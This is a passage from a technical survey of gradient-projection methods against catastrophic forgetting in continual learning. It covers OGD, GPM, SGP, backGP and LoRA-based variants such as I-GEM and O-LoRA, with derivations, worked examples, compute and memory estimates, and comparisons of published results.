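| PCA-OGD | 52.5 | 79.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Both versions of OGD did better than A-GEM on task 10, but were 13 and 21 points behind it on task 1. This would be expected if OGD's stored directions become less accurate with age, because A-GEM recomputes its reference gradient at every step. The loss in new learning was small, about one point on the last task.

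### When old predictions provably stay the same

There is a limiting case in which stored directions never go out of date. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of two output gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

It measures how much a training step that changes the output on x′ also changes the output on x. In a suitably initialized network, the kernel stays nearly constant during training if the layers are very wide. In the limit of infinite width, known as the neural tangent kernel regime, the output is a linear function of the parameters:

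f(x; θ) = f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0) · (θ − θ_0)

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) prove in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* that OGD does not forget in this regime. Every later update is orthogonal to the stored gradient of an old example x, so the sum of those updates is too. The output on x therefore stays exactly what it was when x's task ended, however many tasks follow.

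The theorem covers only training examples whose gradients are stored. It guarantees that old predictions are preserved, whether or not they are correct. For linear regression, Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) show in *The Ideal Continual Learner* that OGD converges to a solution that is optimal for all tasks, if one exists.

Real networks have finite width, so their output gradients change during training. To measure the effect, Bennani and colleagues built OGD+, which also stores old examples and recomputes their gradients at the end of each task. The table shows average forgetting in percentage points. The ratio of parameters to training examples per task roughly indicates how close each network is to the kernel regime.

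| Benchmark | Parameters per training example | Forgetting with OGD | Forgetting with OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| Bird photographs (CUB-200) | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Refreshing the stored directions cut forgetting by about half on Rotated MNIST, so outdated directions explain much of the forgetting there. Some of the gain may instead come from protecting more directions overall, because the published algorithm adds the fresh directions to the old ones rather than replacing them. Refreshing made no clear difference on the other two benchmarks, where the networks have more parameters per example. OGD forgot 13 to 21 points on those benchmarks, probably because the stored directions cover only a small part of the old data.

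Doan and colleagues measured the kernel directly and found that it kept changing from task to task on the MNIST benchmarks but hardly changed after the first task on Split CIFAR-100. There, OGD reached 69.8% accuracy and A-GEM 47.6%. This fits the theory, but A-GEM also did worse than plain training (56.1%), whereas Chaudhry and colleagues had found it 19 points better than plain training. Doan and colleagues made up to 50 passes over each task instead of one, which may have hurt A-GEM.

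Extra width reduces forgetting only when it also reduces feature learning, according to *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025). A network in the kernel regime combines fixed features and learns no new ones. Networks that do learn new features can forget a great deal, depending on how similar the tasks are.

Outdated directions can also reduce the capacity left for learning new tasks. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) simulates tasks whose features rotate slightly at each step. If the stored directions aren't adjusted for this rotation, each rotated copy of an old direction counts as new, and the protected set keeps growing. An estimate that adjusts to the rotation treated the copies as one set of about four directions and kept 93% of the network's capacity free. For language models, *Dynamic Orthogonal Continual Fine-tuning for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgettings* (2025)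 tracks such changes without using old data, assuming that all tasks share most of a small set of underlying directions.

### Storing fewer directions

PCA-OGD reduces storage with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Doan and colleagues computed 3,000 gradients per task and kept only the top directions. On Rotated MNIST, 100 of these directions protected old tasks about as well as 200 individual gradients. PCA-OGD had little advantage on Permuted MNIST, because scrambling the pixels makes the gradients less alike. The top 200 directions accounted for 72% of the variation there, compared with 91% on Rotated MNIST.

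The compression happens only after PCA-OGD has collected all the gradients. At 7 billion parameters, 3,000 gradients would temporarily take 42 TB.

SketchOGD avoids this peak by keeping a fixed number k of running sums, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of gradients or tasks. For each new gradient, it draws k random numbers, one for each sum, and multiplies the gradient by that number before adding it to the sum. Before the next task, it orthogonalizes the sums and uses them as the protected directions. The table compares accuracy in percent for stores of roughly equal size, with full OGD as a reference.

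| Method | Rotated MNIST | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.2 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| OGD, random selection of gradients | 84.7 | 81.9 | 67.2 |
| PCA-OGD | 84.9 | 82.1 | 67.4 |
| SketchOGD, simplest version | 86.5 | 83.2 | 67.6 |
| OGD, all 4,800 gradients | 88.8 | 83.8 | 67.5 |

SketchOGD was the best of the compressed versions, but a random selection of gradients provided most of the benefit, recovering 8.5 of the 10.4 points that full OGD gained over plain training on Permuted MNIST. The sketches in this experiment had 1,200 columns, which would take about 17 TB for the 7-billion-parameter model. Compression on this scale stops the store from growing, but the store is still far too large for a language model.

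Min, Ahn and Azizan (2022), in *One-Pass Learning via Bridging Orthogonal Gradient Descent and Recursive Least-Squares*, adapted OGD to data that arrives one example at a time. Their method, ORFit, takes a single step per example and chooses its length so that the network fits the new example exactly:

η = (f(x) − y) / (∇f(x) · g̃)

ORFit updates its principal directions after every example and keeps only the top m. For linear models with more parameters than examples, one pass gives the same solution as unlimited passes of ordinary gradient descent, as long as m is large enough to keep every direction. In the main test, a linear model learned to estimate the rotation of handwritten 2s from 100 images with only ten stored directions. ORFit forgot less than versions that kept ten random directions or the latest ten. The experiments did not include deep networks.

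### Choosing when to project

SFAO, a method from Singh and colleagues, projects only some updates. It compares each new gradient with a random sample of stored gradients and finds the highest cosine similarity. It uses the gradient unchanged if that value is above an upper threshold, skips the update if it is below a lower threshold, and otherwise projects the gradient as OGD does. It also avoids storing redundant gradients.

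On five tasks of Permuted MNIST, this reduced the store from 7,278 MB to 155 MB. Average accuracy was 76.1% to 78.9%, depending on the threshold, compared with 79.3% for OGD. Accuracy fell further on Split CIFAR-10, from 68.0% with OGD to between 61.5% and 65.3%. For a network of this size, the reduction in memory is equivalent to storing about 65 gradients instead of about 3,060. Ordinary OGD with a smaller random store, which had done well in the SketchOGD experiments, might therefore achieve much of the same reduction.

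The rule for accepting gradients can also let through harmful updates, because it tests the highest cosine between the new gradient and those in the sample, not the lowest. A gradient with a cosine of 0.9 to one stored gradient and −0.4 to another would pass unchanged and, to first order, raise the loss that produced the second. This contradicts Singh and colleagues, who argue that an accepted update is safe for every gradient in the sample because even the lowest cosine is then non-negative.

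## Building a protected subspace for each layer

Gradient projection memory (GPM) protects old tasks by storing directions from each layer's inputs instead of whole gradients. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a gradient has 16.8 million entries, while an input direction has 4,096. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) bases the method on the fact that the gradient of a layer's weights is always a combination of the inputs the layer received.

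### Why inputs can replace gradients

A linear layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W, giving the output Wx. Let δ be the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to these outputs. The weight W_ij multiplies input j and adds the result to output i, so its own slope is δ_i x_j. For all weights together, this gives

∇L = δxᵀ

Every row of this gradient matrix is a multiple of the input x. The gradient for a batch is the sum of the per-example matrices, so each of its rows is a linear combination of the batch's inputs. This holds for any loss and for any linear layer in a deep network, where x is the output of the previous layer. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to many small patches of an image, so each row of its gradient is a linear combination of those patches.

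If a weight change ΔW satisfies ΔWx = 0 for an old input x, then (W + ΔW)x = Wx, and the layer's output for that example stays the same. If this holds in every layer, each layer still passes the same values to the next, so the network's final output doesn't change. This guarantee is exact for steps of any size, while those of GEM and OGD hold only to first order in ordinary networks. The stored directions also don't go out of date, because each layer keeps receiving the same inputs for old examples.

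The argument covers only weight matrices. Biases and normalization parameters can also change old outputs, so Saha and colleagues used networks without biases and froze the normalization parameters after the first task. The constraint is also stricter than OGD's because it preserves everything a layer computes from an old example, even what later layers don't use.

### From activations to protected directions

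GPM trains on the first task without constraints. It then passes a small random sample of the task's examples through the network (100 to 300 in the experiments) and collects each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix R. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of R gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σ that measures how strongly the inputs extend along it. GPM keeps the first k directions, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

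σ_1² + … + σ_k² ≥ ε × (sum of all σ_i²)

The threshold ε was between 0.95 and 1 in the experiments. The chosen directions become the columns of a matrix M. During later tasks, GPM replaces each layer's gradient G with

G − GMMᵀ

This removes the part of every row that lies in the span of the stored directions.

For example, suppose a layer has three inputs and one output, and the sample from the first task contains two input vectors, (4, 3, 0) and (3, 4, 0). The matrix of these vectors has singular values 7 and 1. The main direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, accounts for 49/50 = 98% of the sum of squared singular values, and (1, −1, 0)/√2 accounts for the other 2%. With ε = 0.95, GPM stores only the main direction.

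The second task's input is (2, 0, 1) with δ = 1, so the gradient is (2, 0, 1). The gradient's component along the stored direction is (1, 1, 0), and subtracting it leaves (1, −1, 1). With ε = 0.99, GPM would have stored both directions, and the projection would have left (0, 0, 1). The table shows how much a step with η = 0.1 changes the layer's output for each input.

| Update | Old input (4, 3, 0) | Old input (3, 4, 0) | New input (2, 0, 1) |
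|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GPM, ε = 0.95 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| GPM, ε = 0.99 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The higher threshold protects the old outputs completely, but the layer learns the new task a third as fast as it does with the lower threshold.

When the second task ends, GPM collects a new sample of inputs and subtracts the part that the stored directions already cover. It applies the SVD to the remainder and adds the fewest directions that, together with the stored ones, reach the threshold. Suppose ε is 0.95 and the sample contains only (2, 0, 1), whose squared length is 5. The stored direction covers 2 of the 5, so GPM also stores the direction of the remainder, (1, −1, 1). This leaves one of the three directions free, so every later update must be a multiple of (1, −1, −2).

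The threshold applies to a whole task's sample, so a direction that only one class needs may contribute too little to pass it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore build the subspace class by class in *Class Gradient Projection For Continual Learning* (2022). Their full method, which also merges similar classes and adds a term to the loss, improved on earlier results for CIFAR-100 by 2.0%. However, covering each class separately is likely to use up the free directions sooner.

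### The cost for one large layer

Consider a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and k stored directions. GPM first computes GM and then multiplies the result by Mᵀ. Each product takes 2k × 4,096² operations, for a total of 4k × 4,096². Training the layer on N tokens takes 6N × 4,096² operations, so projection adds a share of

4k / (6N) = 2k / (3N)

For k = 1,000 and N = 100,000, this is 0.7% of the training arithmetic. This percentage doesn't depend on the layer's size, and it depends on the number of old tasks only through k. Computing MMᵀ in advance makes the amount of arithmetic independent of k, at 1.4% of the training arithmetic in this example. That method requires less arithmetic once k exceeds 2,048, half the number of inputs.

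Projection takes relatively more compute when batches are small, because each update needs one projection however few tokens it uses. Reducing the batch from 100,000 tokens per update to 1,000 raises the compute for projection from 0.7% to 67% of the compute for the rest of the update. Gradient accumulation avoids this because GPM projects only the accumulated gradient.

The 1,000 directions take 8 MB in 16-bit numbers, while 1,000 OGD gradients for the same layer would take 34 GB. GPM's storage is also limited, because a layer with 4,096 inputs has at most 4,096 perpendicular directions. If layers with the same input share a set of directions, full sets for all layers of a LLaMA-style model with 7 billion parameters would take about 11 GB, less than one of GEM's reference gradients. But in layers with many more inputs than outputs, the directions can take more space than the weights. The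 first layer of the usual MNIST network has 784 inputs and 100 outputs, so a full set is almost eight times as large as its weight matrix.

GPM runs one SVD per layer after each task. Storing the example layer's inputs for 100,000 tokens takes 0.8 GB, and decomposing them takes roughly as much arithmetic as one training step on the same tokens. GPUs perform an SVD much less efficiently than ordinary training, because many of its operations can't start until earlier ones finish. The SVDs add little to the training time if a task lasts thousands of steps, but can add considerably more if tasks are short. In the experiments by Saha and colleagues, updating the stored directions took between 0.2% and 6% of the training time on three benchmarks. On the fourth, with only ten passes over small tasks, it took 30%.

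### GPM's results on image tasks

Saha and colleagues tested GPM on ten tasks of Permuted MNIST without task labels, ten tasks of Split CIFAR-100, and 20 tasks of miniImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The networks for the last two had a separate output layer for each task. The table gives final average accuracy in percent and total training time in seconds.

| Method | Permuted MNIST, accuracy | Permuted MNIST, time | Split CIFAR-100, accuracy | Split CIFAR-100, time | miniImageNet, accuracy | miniImageNet, time |
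|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 93.9 | 245 | 72.5 | 770 | 60.4 | 3,387 |
| Experience replay | 87.2 | 259 | 71.7 | 1,147 | 58.9 | 2,775 |
| EWC | 90.0 | 645 | 68.8 | 1,352 | 52.0 | 4,138 |
| A-GEM | 83.6 | 445 | 64.0 | 2,678 | 57.2 | 6,069 |
| GEM | 83.4 | 1,639 | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| OGD | 82.6 | 1,658 | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| All tasks trained together | 96.7 | n/a | 79.6 | n/a | 69.5 | n/a |

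GPM was the most accurate continual method on all three benchmarks and trained almost seven times as fast as GEM and OGD on Permuted MNIST. On MNIST, its lead over replay shrank from 6.7 points to 1.1 when the networks made one pass over each task instead of five. On CIFAR-100, the lead was only slightly larger than the spread between runs.

On MNIST, GPM's stored directions took about 400 times less memory than OGD's gradients, but they still came to about 430,000 numbers, nearly five times the number of weights in the network.

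GPM also did worse than replay when the model had to tell all classes apart. With the ten digits arriving one at a time, GPM reached 70.7% accuracy, while a method that replays generated images reached 81.8%. Saha and colleagues believe that some replay is unavoidable in this setting.

GPM's backward transfer rounded to 0.00 on both CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, but its final accuracy was 7 and 9 points lower, respectively, than that of joint training. Since GPM hardly forgot anything, it must have learned the individual tasks less well than joint training did.

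### Running out of free directions

GPM only adds directions to the protected subspace, so each task leaves fewer free directions for the next. The table shows how much of the space was protected in one run on Split CIFAR-100.

| Layer | Inputs | Directions stored after 1 task | Directions stored after 10 tasks | Share of the space used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 48 | 7 | 22 | 46% |
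| Convolution 2 | 576 | 125 | 417 | 72% |
| Convolution 3 | 512 | 197 | 473 | 92% |
| Fully connected 1 | 1,024 | 80 | 769 | 75% |
| Fully connected 2 | 2,048 | 98 | 1,012 | 49% |

The third convolutional layer had 39 free directions and had used 26 on the last task, so it would probably have filled up within two more tasks. Later tasks used more directions than they would have at a constant threshold because the threshold rose from 0.970 to 0.997 over the sequence.

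On Permuted MNIST, the protected subspace for the second layer covered all 100 of the layer's input dimensions after six tasks. The layer's projected gradient was zero from then on, and the network had to learn the last four tasks with its other layers. Dissimilar tasks use up the space faster. On a sequence of five unrelated image collections, GPM had blocked 78% of the gradient space by the end. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that a network of fixed size could not learn hundreds of such tasks this way.

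A task can also be unlearnable while most directions are still free. *TRGP* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the second task is the first with the sign of every input reversed and the labels unchanged. The right solution is to replace W with −W. But the new inputs span the same directions as the old ones, so projection removes the whole gradient and the layer learns nothing. More generally, GPM restricts a new task most when its inputs resemble those of an old task, which is also when old knowledge should be most useful.

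### Loosening the constraint

TRGP lets a new task reuse the blocked part of the weights without changing it. At the start of a task, it computes the gradient on one batch and measures what share of that gradient lies in each old task's subspace. If the share is above a threshold, the old task counts as related in that layer. TRGP then learns a small matrix that rescales the old weights within the related task's subspace, for the new task only. In the example with reversed signs, multiplying the old weights by −1 gives exactly the right weights. The network needs the task label at test time to apply the right scaling, and TRGP has to store the scaling matrices for every task.

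Scaled gradient projection (SGP), which Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, developed, allows small updates along the less important stored directions. It gives direction i the importance

λ_i = (α + 1)σ_i / (ασ_i + σ_max)

and multiplies the gradient along that direction by 1 − λ_i. The direction with the largest singular value gets λ = 1, which blocks it completely. A larger α moves the other values toward 1 and makes the method more like GPM. In the earlier example with singular values of 7 and 1, α = 10 gives the second direction an importance of 11/17 ≈ 0.65, so 35% of the gradient along it remains.

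After each task, SGP adds the new importance values to the old ones, up to a maximum of 1. These values can only grow, so SGP delays exhaustion but doesn't prevent it. The delay can be long, however. After 20 tasks, SGP had completely blocked only about 37% of the stored directions in the last hidden layer of one network and 18% in another.

*Flattening Sharpness for Dynamic Gradient Projection Memory Benefits Continual Learning* (2021) examines how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Of the methods compared, GPM had the sharpest loss on a newly learned task, which Deng, Chen and colleagues attribute to the lack of free directions. Their method, FS-DGPM, searches for flatter minima by minimizing the loss at the worst nearby point instead of at the current weights. It also learns the importance of each stored direction during training, which requires a replay buffer.

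Saha and Roy collected results for all four methods on Split CIFAR-100.

| Method | Accuracy | Backward transfer | Training time relative to GPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 72.48% | 0.00 | 1 |
| FS-DGPM | 74.33% | −0.03 | about 10 |
| TRGP | 74.46% | −0.01 | up to 1.78 |
| SGP | 76.05% | −0.01 | up to 1.17 |

SGP had the highest accuracy and added the least training time. Its gain comes from learning new tasks better. Just after training on each task, it was about five points more accurate than GPM, and it lost only a little of that later. The best α ranged from 1 to 10 across the three image benchmarks, so it needs tuning. FS-DGPM's advantage over GPM is smaller than it appears in the table, because GPM reached 73.18% when Deng and colleagues ran it. Most of that gain came from flatter minima, which gave 73.96% without the learned importance values.

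### Faster subspaces for vision-language models

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing the Modality Gap*, adapted the approach to CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. For each layer, their fast null-space projection stores a Gram matrix XᵀX, where the rows of X are the layer's input vectors. If these vectors have d entries, the matrix is d × d, however many examples went into it. The method scales each task's Gram matrix to the same overall magnitude and adds it to a running sum, so storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) had already summed such matrices across tasks.

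The Gram matrix's eigenvectors are the directions that an SVD of the inputs would give, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. Because the matrix is symmetric, a specialized eigendecomposition can find both 5 to 9 times as fast as an SVD. The method treats the directions with the smallest eigenvalues as free, up to 15% of the total. This is looser than GPM, which left at most 5% unprotected in its experiments.

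Peng, Liu and colleagues trained only the feed-forward layers of CLIP's image encoder, which have 57 million weights, on 11 image collections. The Gram matrices took 462 MiB, about twice the memory of these weights stored as 32-bit numbers. Each training step took 0.63 seconds and used 10.8 GB of GPU memory, compared with 2.37 seconds and 34.0 GB for GIFT, an earlier method that trains all of CLIP's weights on extra synthetic images. Much of this saving comes from training fewer weights and using no synthetic images. The comparison doesn't include times for training the same layers without projection, so it doesn't show how much time projection adds.

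Projection alone gave a final average accuracy of 86.5%, compared with 85.5% for the best earlier method and 89.2% for training a separate model on each task. But accuracy on collections the model had not yet trained on was 61.3%, down from 65.4% for the original CLIP. The Gram matrices contain only inputs from the new tasks, so they can't protect everything CLIP learned in pretraining. Adding a second loss term that keeps the model close to the original CLIP on 1,000 reference images raised accuracy on these unseen collections to 65.2%, but also increased the time per step to 1.48 seconds.

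Large pretrained models usually have the same problem because their pretraining data is unavailable. *PLATE* (2026) estimates the important directions from the weights instead. It assumes that a direction shared by many neurons in a layer was important in pretraining, so the protection is only approximate.

Adding up Gram matrices can hide directions that matter to only one task. If a direction accounts for 10% of one task's total and nothing in the other ten, it accounts for only about 1% of the sum, so the method may leave it unprotected. Peng, Liu and colleagues mention this as a limitation. GPM avoids it by applying its threshold to each task separately, but it never releases a direction once stored.

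*Learning in the Null Space* (2026) avoids the projection step. It also finds the directions in which old inputs have almost no component, but it freezes them as a basis and trains only a matrix of coefficients for combining them. Every update therefore stays within these directions, regardless of the optimizer.

### Old gradients or high curvature

In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that projection works mainly by avoiding the few directions in which the loss on old tasks curves sharply upward. They attribute little of its benefit to avoiding the gradients of old tasks, which is the usual explanation.

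They trained several kinds of networks on one task and then on a second without any protection. If the old task has reached a minimum, a total weight change Δθ raises its loss by approximately

½ × alignment × ‖Δθ‖² × average curvature

The alignment is the curvature along Δθ divided by the average curvature over all directions. A random change has an alignment of about 1. If a network had ten parameters and the loss curved along only one of them, a change along that parameter would have an alignment of 10.

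In the experiments, the alignment was around 1,000 during the first 80 steps of the new task. It was high even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. Nearly 10% of the update lay along the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature. The first-order formula, evaluated at the end of the old task, explained little of the forgetting and sometimes predicted an improvement. The second-order estimate followed the actual forgetting closely at first.

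The gradient is δxᵀ, where x is the input after passing through the earlier layers and δ is the error after passing back through the later ones. After training, these layers amplify a few directions far more than the rest, so even unrelated tasks end up with similar x and δ. Projection removes the old input directions from the gradient but leaves the error directions unchanged. In the tests, it reduced the alignment from around 1,000 to around 100.

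If this is right, removing the sensitive error directions as well should reduce forgetting further. Peng, Zhang and colleagues tested this with backGP. They used a modern image network and added a regularization term to help the network learn new tasks. Accuracy and backward transfer are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPM, accuracy | GPM with backGP, accuracy | GPM, backward transfer | GPM with backGP, backward transfer |
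|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 80.19 | 86.32 | −8.97 | −0.85 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 77.56 | 89.75 | −14.89 | −0.35 |
| TinyImageNet, 25 tasks | 63.49 | 72.70 | −13.55 | −0.06 |

BackGP almost eliminated forgetting but lowered accuracy on newly learned tasks by two to four points. The large reduction in forgetting is a good practical reason to protect both sides of each layer, but it is weaker evidence for the curvature explanation, because extra constraints should reduce forgetting under almost any explanation. A fairer test would compare backGP with a stricter input threshold that blocks the same number of directions. The networks also needed one linear layer frozen in each block, because the baseline methods still forgot catastrophically without it.

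Whether forgetting is attributed to gradients or to curvature also depends on where the gradient is measured. At the end of the old task the gradient is close to zero, so a first-order estimate from that point has to be small. Suppose the old loss is half the squared distance from its minimum, and the new task moves the weights away from that minimum in a straight line, in ten steps of length 0.1. The old loss rises by 0.5. The gradient at the starting point gives an estimate of zero, so measured from there the forgetting is a curvature effect. Adding up first-order estimates with a fresh gradient at each step gives 0.45, so most of the same forgetting can also be described as gradient conflict. The result is another reason not to reuse a stored loss gradient, but it doesn't count against GEM, which computes fresh gradients at every step.

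It also doesn't contradict the reasoning behind GPM, which preserves each layer's outputs and never uses old loss gradients. Near a minimum that fits the old data well, the directions of high curvature are largely those that change the old outputs most, so avoiding high curvature is almost the same as preserving old outputs. BackGP does use old gradients, because it finds its error directions from the gradients of the old loss with respect to each layer's outputs.

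The theory is narrower than the experiments. It covers only the first step of the new task in linear networks, and assumes that the new inputs are a random rotation of the old ones. Peng, Zhang and colleagues do not explain how the alignment arises in ordinary nonlinear networks.

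## Projecting inside low-rank adapters of language models

Developers often adapt a language model by training only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small pairs of matrices added to weight matrices that stay frozen. The frozen weights need no gradients, so the gradient vectors that GEM stores and compares are hundreds of times shorter. The passes over old examples still take a lot of computation because they run through the whole model.

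### How an adapter shortens the gradient

For an input x, a layer with weight matrix W and an adapter computes

Wx + ABx

The matrix B turns the input into r numbers, where the rank r is small, for example 8. The matrix A expands these into a vector the same size as the layer's output. A starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. After training, developers can add AB to W, so the finished model is no larger or slower than the original.

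For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter of rank 8 has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, 256 times fewer than the layer has weights. A 7-billion-parameter model with adapters on two such matrices in each of its 32 layers has 4.2 million trainable parameters. One reference gradient for these parameters takes 17 MB in 32-bit numbers, and twenty take 336 MB. Twenty gradients for all the model's weights would take 280 GB, even in 16-bit numbers.

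The saving depends on the size of the adapters. The 69 GB calculated earlier for *From Weights to Features* is much larger because its adapters have rank 256 and cover all linear layers.

Adapters reduce the computation for the reference gradients by only about a third. Training no longer computes gradients for the frozen weights, but it still has to compute every layer's output and propagate the error back to the earlier adapters. This takes four of the usual six operations per weight and token. In the earlier example with 20 tasks of 64 stored texts each, the reference gradients would take about 90 seconds per step instead of 134. Processing the new batch also takes a third less time, so the reference gradients still take 40 times as long as the batch.

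GEM's first-order guarantee holds for the whole model even though the constraints cover only the adapters, because the other weights are frozen. However, the projection finds the permitted vector closest to the gradient in the entries of the adapter matrices A and B, which may not produce the closest permitted change to the model's weights. For example, multiplying A by 10 and dividing B by 10 leaves the model unchanged but makes the gradient for A ten times smaller and the gradient for B ten times larger, so the same conflict between tasks can lead to a different correction.

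### A faster projection: I-GEM

Tekmen and colleagues developed I-GEM (iterative GEM) to avoid the slow CPU solver. It runs a few gradient steps on GEM's dual problem and sets any multiplier that becomes negative to zero:

v ← max(0, v − η_v (GGᵀv + Gg))

The step size η_v is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of GGᵀ. Everything stays on the GPU. I-GEM starts from the previous training step's multipliers, which are usually a good guess because the gradients change little between steps.

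In the worked example with two earlier tasks, the exact multipliers were (1, 0). The largest eigenvalue of GGᵀ is 1.6, so the step size can be 0.625. Starting from zero, the multipliers become (0.625, 0.125), then (0.81, 0), then (0.93, 0). After these three steps, the projected gradient is (−0.07, 0.5, 1), while the exact solution is (0, 0.5, 1). A training step with η = 0.1 would raise the first earlier task's loss by 0.007, compared with 0.1 without projection, so the approximation removes 93% of the increase. A better starting point would remove more.

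I-GEM's speedup comes from avoiding the external solver and the transfers to the CPU, not from doing less arithmetic. With t earlier tasks, P trainable parameters and three steps, I-GEM takes about 16tP operations, while the exact projection takes (t² + 5t)P. For two earlier tasks, that is 32P against 14P, and I-GEM needs fewer operations only when there are more than eleven earlier tasks. An exact solver on the GPU could also avoid the external solver and the transfers, and with two earlier tasks it would only have to try four combinations of active constraints.

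Tekmen and colleagues tested I-GEM on GPT-2 with 355 million parameters and adapters of rank 8. They built three tasks from AG News, a collection of news items in four categories, by varying the share of each category. The table gives averages over five random seeds, with the standard deviation for accuracy.

| Method | Time per projection | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | 1.96 s | 77.45% ± 3.26 |
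| I-GEM | 0.0022 s | 77.41% ± 3.25 |
| A-GEM | 0.0002 s | 76.01% ± 1.79 |

I-GEM's projection was about 900 times as fast as GEM's, and the two methods had practically the same accuracy. Tekmen and colleagues call I-GEM decisively more accurate than A-GEM, but the gap of 1.4 points is smaller than the standard deviation of either method. All three methods lost about 10 or 11 points on earlier tasks. The comparison has no run without protection against forgetting, so it is unclear how much forgetting any of them prevented.

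These times exclude the passes over stored examples, which I-GEM does not reduce. The passes are manageable with two earlier tasks, but in the 7-billion-parameter example with 20 tasks, a faster projection would save at most a few seconds out of more than 90.

### A separate adapter for each task

*Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed O-LoRA, which compares the new adapter with the old ones and so needs no passes over old data. The method assumes that a trained adapter already contains the main directions of its task's updates, so these directions can replace the gradients that OGD would store.

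Each task gets its own adapter, and the adapters of earlier tasks stay frozen. The new task's loss includes the penalty

λ Σ ‖A_iᵀA_t‖², with i running over the earlier tasks

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero if every column of A_t is orthogonal to every column of the old matrices. O-LoRA only encourages this through the loss, so unlike a projection, it doesn't guarantee orthogonality.

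O-LoRA has to keep the old matrices A_i even after merging the adapters into the weights. In the example with rank 8 and 64 adapted matrices, the A_i for 20 tasks take up 84 MB when stored as 16-bit numbers. Computing the penalty takes a few millionths of the computation needed to process a batch of 32 texts.

The orthogonality protects old tasks less strongly than GPM does. Since A starts at zero, plain gradient descent builds its columns from the error vectors δ of the old task. Keeping new columns orthogonal to the old ones can therefore protect the old loss to first order, but only for errors within the few directions of the old adapter. The old outputs can still change in every other direction.

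*KeepLoRA* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes O-LoRA's constraint as applying to the other matrix, the one that multiplies the input. This version also can let a new adapter change the outputs for old inputs. Suppose the old adapter uses only the first entry of its input and the new one uses only the second. The two are orthogonal, but the new adapter still changes the output for the old input (4, 3, 0), because the second entry is 3.

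Wang and colleagues tested O-LoRA on T5-large, a language model with about 770 million parameters. They used a standard set of text classification tasks and a longer sequence of 15 tasks. The table gives final average accuracy in percent, averaged over three task orders.

| Training | Standard benchmark | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, tasks in sequence | 28.5 | 7.4 |
| One adapter, tasks in sequence | 43.7 | 1.6 |
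| New adapter for each task, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| All tasks trained together | 80.0 | 76.5 |

Most of the improvement over a single adapter came from freezing each adapter and starting a new one. The orthogonality penalty added 9.4 points on the standard benchmark and 8.4 on the longer sequence. In the 15-task runs, the penalty's weight λ ranged from 0.02 to 5 depending on the task and the order, and it is hard to tune when future tasks are unknown.

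The penalty mattered more for LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. In one task order, O-LoRA reached 76.8%, a single adapter reached 46.7%, and new adapters without the penalty reached 33.1%. O-LoRA also preserved more general knowledge. Before the sequence, the model scored 37.5% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Afterwards it scored 33.6% with O-LoRA, 28.6% with new adapters without the penalty, and 23.3% with a single adapter.

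### Time and memory on a 9-billion-parameter model

The June 2026 measurements on Gemma-2 9B in *From Weights to Features* also cover O-LoRA and two more penalty methods, synaptic intelligence (SI) and memory aware synapses (MAS). SI rates each parameter by how much it helped reduce the loss, and MAS by how strongly it affects the output.

| Method | Time per step | GPU memory | Storage per earlier task |
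|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected training | 1.70 s | 30.0 GB | none |
| O-LoRA | 1.78 s | 21.4 GB | 0.45 GB |
| EWC | 1.80 s | 37.3 GB | 6.5 GB |
| SI | 1.89 s | 47.7 GB | 6.5 GB |
| MAS | 1.91 s | 37.3 GB | 6.5 GB |

These methods added at most about 12% to the time per step because they don't pass old examples through the model. The penalty methods instead need 7 to 18 GB of extra GPU memory.

O-LoRA's memory figure is low because it was measured with adapters of rank 16, while every other method used rank 256, not because the method itself saves memory. The smaller adapters probably also made O-LoRA's training steps slightly faster. The run covered only two tasks, so the penalty involved only one old adapter.

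The same paper compared final scores on two benchmarks, one of eight varied tasks and one of ten biomedical tasks, with O-LoRA at rank 32. The final score is the average score just after training on each task plus the average change since then. O-LoRA's gain over unprotected training therefore has one part from learning new tasks better and another from forgetting less. All values are in points out of 100.

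| Model and benchmark | Unprotected | O-LoRA | Gain from learning | Gain from less forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, varied tasks | 37.9 | 62.7 | +8.4 | +16.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, varied tasks | 55.6 | 60.2 | +2.1 | +2.4 |
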